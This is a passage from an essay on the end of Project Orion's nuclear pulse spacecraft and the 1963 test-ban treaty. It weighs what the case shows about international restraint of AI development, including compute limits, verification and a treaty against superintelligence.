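The Nixon administration cancelled the programme in 1973 anyway. Engineers had successfully tested the engine on the ground, but the government had not approved a mission that needed it. Orion depended on the same hope of sending people to Mars, and Woodcock did not think its advantage on a first trip there was decisive. So even if NASA had agreed to support Orion in 1964, the project would probably have ended by the early 1970s.

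NERVA's cancellation doesn't prove that the treaty made no difference in 1964. The nuclear rocket lasted eight years longer than Orion, and with that much more time Taylor's successors might have carried out their underground tests and learned whether the pusher plate would survive. Only Orion was illegal under the treaty, but the nuclear rocket already had powerful sponsors before 1963, so the treaty may not explain the gap. NERVA's cancellation also leaves open whether a successful Orion would have created its own demand. A president might have ordered a large expedition once a ship made it practical, although the cuts to NASA's budget after the mid-1960s make this hard to believe.

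### A contributing cause, and a barrier to revival

The treaty is best described as one of several causes of Orion's end in 1965. It came after a long series of refusals but before the last one, and it gave NASA another reason to refuse. Its separate effect is hard to judge because fear of fallout helped produce the treaty and also hurt Orion directly. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of George Dyson's history, says that growing awareness of the dangers of fallout undermined the project's remaining support. Bille writes that even some officers who liked Orion became wary of the fallout from testing it, and that the treaty made it "all the more problematical". Without the treaty, Orion would probably still have faced most of that fear in 1964, as well as opposition from Brown, whose objections in 1962 were about risk and military need.

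The refusals of 1960 to 1964 have little bearing on how the treaty would affect a later revival, because a new sponsor would face the ban from the start. Interest in the idea has survived among engineers, including at NASA. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2000 that nuclear pulse propulsion deserved serious reconsideration. But they thought it "highly unlikely" that the original Orion would be acceptable by the political and environmental standards of their time, and they turned to newer versions that might avoid some of the objections.

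The treaty could reasonably be expected to stop a government from reviving Orion, but this has never been clearly tested. No government is known to have offered serious money for the ship since 1965 and then withdrawn it for legal reasons. The treaty never bound France or China, and neither is known to have tried to build an Orion, though both may have been responding to the same pressures as the countries that signed.

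## What Orion can show about restraining AI

People who argue that the world could decline to build dangerously capable AI need examples of powerful technologies that nobody built. Sceptics reply that competition makes such restraint unlikely, because anyone who holds back leaves the work to somebody less careful. Orion looks like a useful counterexample. It was meant to make fast trips to the planets, a treaty outlawed it, and more than sixty years later nobody has built one. But few people who write about restraining AI mention Orion, and those who do say very little about it.

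### Who cites Orion

In a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas made the general argument that people underestimate how often restraint has happened, because they remember the weapons that exist while unbuilt ones become obscure. When people remember an unbuilt technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it had. His examples of restraint include "death dust" radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict.

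Orion would suit this argument well, but the essay doesn't name it. Maas comes closest when he mentions "exotic nuclear delivery systems" that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. Another version of the essay adds Casaba-Howitzer, a proposed weapon that grew out of the Orion work and would have used a nuclear charge to fire a narrow jet of plasma at its target. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) lists nuclear-powered aircraft and nuclear-ramjet missiles among the weapons that treaties or bureaucratic infighting helped to stop, but not Orion. Maas has also compiled a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, which may include Orion, but he says many of them need much more investigation.

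Jeffrey Heninger names Orion in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay published by AI Impacts. He is a researcher at the group, which studies how societies respond to powerful new technologies. The essay argues that ordinary regulation could stop AI progress for decades without a global police state. Its main example is nuclear power in the United States, where regulation made new plants uneconomical while the rest of the economy kept growing. The essay mentions Orion in a single clause, in a list of technologies "proposed but not developed" that also includes atomic gardening (irradiating plants to produce useful mutations) and nuclear explosions for construction. Heninger doesn't explain why nobody developed them.

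AI Impacts also keeps a list of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which includes nuclear explosions for construction but not Orion. It includes Excalibur, a 1980s plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, but not among the technologies that people may have given up out of concern for others. Maas attributes the end of Excalibur to worries about risk and treaty commitments. AI Impacts has not investigated the case, so it may not have meant to disagree with Maas, but the difference shows how much these lists depend on judgements about motive.

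### Did anyone resist a temptation?

AI Impacts has a stricter standard than Maas. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Orion qualifies only if someone gave up something valuable for other people's sake.

Giving up Orion probably took little restraint, because the US government was the only realistic buyer and its officials mostly didn't want the ship. McNamara and Brown saw little military use for it, and NASA had no approved mission to Mars.

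The motives don't fit well either. The Pentagon worried about cost and risk, while NASA's leaders, if Dyson read them correctly, worried about a public disaster that would damage the agency. Fallout is the kind of harm AI Impacts has in mind, since it would have reached people all over the world who had no say in the matter, but no known document shows an official refusing Orion mainly for that reason. Dyson comes closest to meeting the standard because he loved the project and still supported the treaty, although by then he had no power to continue or stop Orion.

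The treaty itself doesn't seem to count as an act of restraint in Maas's sense, which requires an indefinite decision about the technology. Its negotiators made an indefinite commitment, but they weren't thinking about Orion. The officials who did make decisions about Orion only declined to pay for it at the time.

Nuclear construction is a better example of a deliberate sacrifice. The treaty also restricted plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Harriman knew that Americans had hopes for such projects when he gave up the exemption for them, although he did so to get a withdrawal clause.

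The ban on Orion was a by-product of the test-ban treaty, so its value as an example of restraint depends on what it is supposed to prove. Orion is poor evidence that people can recognise a tempting technology and refuse it because it is dangerous, since hardly anyone faced that choice. It is somewhat better evidence that an international rule can keep a technology out of use for a long time, because a rule can do that even if it was written for another purpose. Heninger writes that bans on frightening technologies work only after a concerted effort. The test ban did take years of effort, but nobody had to campaign against Orion.

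This is uncomfortable for advocates of restraint, because a rule broad enough to enforce will probably stop some things its drafters never considered. A cap on the computing power used to train AI, for example, might block a useful scientific model whose developers had no part in the negotiations, and those developers would have much the same complaint as Orion's engineers.

One reader of Maas's essay objected that his examples mix restraint with ordinary failure. Maas had written that electric cars lost popularity in the early twentieth century because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. The reader thought bad batteries were a much more likely explanation, and pointed out that battery energy density had improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that technical and cultural causes are hard to separate, because culture affects what people find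 useful and therefore what they invest in.

Both readers' points apply to Orion. It failed for an ordinary reason, the lack of a customer, but it lacked one partly because politicians had chosen not to ask for an expedition to Mars. Maas himself warns that it can be hard to work out why a project ended. He says that some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion explains only "a few cases". Judging by most of what officials wrote about Orion, they thought it too expensive or redundant.

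### One sponsor against many developers

Even if Orion counts as restraint, it may not tell us much about AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy, and warns that the analogy inflates expectations about controlling the spread of AI models. Hatz (2025) is more sympathetic in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, partly because the differences show which policies won't transfer. Orion is useful mainly in this way, as a record of the conditions that made restraint easy.

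Maas writes in his Verfassungsblog essay that restraint seems to have been easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI. Orion met all of them, so it was about as easy to stop as a powerful technology can be.

The most important difference between Orion and AI may be who controls the work. Once the Air Force and NASA had both declined to fund Orion, nobody else could continue it. Even a very rich company could not have flown the ship without a government to supply the hundreds of nuclear charges it needed. AI developers do not depend on a government in this way, and there are many of them in several countries. Hatz lists the dominant role of private industry among the main differences between AI and early nuclear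 technology, which governments controlled from the start.

AI research has already continued after losing a sponsor. In the early 1990s, as Maas mentions, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". The same agency, under an earlier name, had been the first to fund Orion. AI research continued because universities and companies could do it on ordinary computers with modest budgets, whereas Orion's engineers had no cheap way to carry on their work.

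### The money at stake

Orion never earned any revenue. Until a ship was ready to fly, a successful test would have led only to a request for more money. AI developers sell their current models while they work on the next ones, so a pause would threaten revenue they already have.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* treats this as a weakness in its own evidence. Its case studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Each could have greatly benefited society, but it isn't clear that any company or government could have captured enough of the benefit to be strongly tempted to pursue it. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, decades of restraint in those fields may be weak evidence of how AI companies would behave.

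AI also involves far more money. Taylor's group spent a total of about $10 million. AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion soon after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and spending has grown a great deal since. A fairer comparison would be with the estimated cost of developing Orion, which was $100 million a year, or roughly $1 billion a year in today's money. The AI Impacts estimate is still about 100 times larger.

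Spending on this scale creates opponents of a ban. Orion had a small staff and few supporters in government, so the treaty's promoters could outlaw it without noticing. Promoters of an AI treaty would face some of the world's largest companies and their investors and customers. AI Impacts makes a similar point about scientists. Researchers made geoengineering taboo while the field was young, but many people have already built careers in AI.

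In his AI Impacts essay, Heninger answers the argument from money by arguing that policymakers don't know that AI will deliver enormous wealth. They know only that people are telling them so, and other technologies have come with similar hype. This fairly describes Brown's position in 1962, when the Air Force was trying to convince him of the value of a fleet of nuclear spaceships. It was also a reasonable argument about AI in 2023, but it is less convincing now that officials can see how much customers pay for AI and how many people use it.

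### Detecting a violation

An Orion flight would have been almost impossible to hide, but training an AI model produces no comparable signal. AI Impacts points out that outsiders can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction but may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

The 1963 treaty covers peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapons tests because an explosion's purpose can be hard to determine even when the explosion is easy to detect. AI raises the same difficulty. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes the argument that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI with human-level abilities, and a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. An AI treaty could avoid having to separate them by banning both, as the 1963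 treaty did with explosions, but that would mean giving up much more, because civilian AI is already far more useful than peaceful nuclear explosions ever were.

Heninger's answer is to regulate the hardware. Only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI chip supply chain, so a government would need to control only a few businesses. Leading models also need a great deal of computing power, which he considers expensive and easy to track. The scale of spending on AI makes it harder to give up, but it also supports his argument, because few developers can afford the largest data centres and those few are easier to find.

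Baker, whose work Hatz describes, studied how countries verified nuclear arms agreements. He thinks verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if verification concentrates on chips and governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance.

But chips are harder to police than nuclear explosions or even nuclear material. They aren't radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble finding hidden ones. And if a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it, which has no direct nuclear parallel.

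Limits on computing power also go out of date. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas mentions that the United States revised its thresholds for what counted as a supercomputer six times in under a decade. They rose more than 400-fold, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. The 1963 treaty has needed no such updates, because engineers can't gradually turn a nuclear explosion into something else.

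Better algorithms could also weaken a hardware limit by letting developers build the same system with fewer chips. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. That seems plausible if the pause covers most of the world's developers, but otherwise the money and talent may move to developers outside it.

The test ban also let the superpowers keep developing warheads, which they wanted most, by testing underground. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963. An AI treaty might offer no such alternative, because a government that wants the most capable AI possible would have no other way to get it if building it were banned. Hatz also reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers saw a common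 interest in it. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what they would gain.

### Stopping a technology before it exists

Orion is in one respect a better precedent for restraining AI than nuclear weapons are, because the test ban outlawed its flights before anyone had built an engine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose parties would promise not to develop AI more intelligent than humans. It models some of its wording on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but notes that the earlier treaty deals with weapons that already exist, while the new one is meant to keep a threat from ever existing.

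Heninger thinks it is much easier to prevent innovation than to stop a working technology from spreading. Once one country has it, others know it is possible and can copy the design. AI Impacts adds that limits on using a technology also slow its development, because engineers learn by building. Nuclear plants in the United States, for example, were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number built. Orion's engineers never built a first engine.

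Superintelligence would be harder to stop at this stage because its developers already have much of what they need, including chips, trained staff and working models to improve on. They can also keep learning from a new system inside the company, so a ban on public release might not slow them much.

A ban on Orion could also tolerate an occasional failure. If a government had broken the treaty and launched a ship from the ground, the fallout might have killed a few dozen people worldwide, and a second launch would have roughly doubled the toll. AI Impacts warns that the danger from AI may not grow this gradually, because a single very powerful system could threaten the whole world. France and China remained free to build an Orion, which turned out not to matter, but two such exceptions to a ban on superintelligence could make the ban useless.
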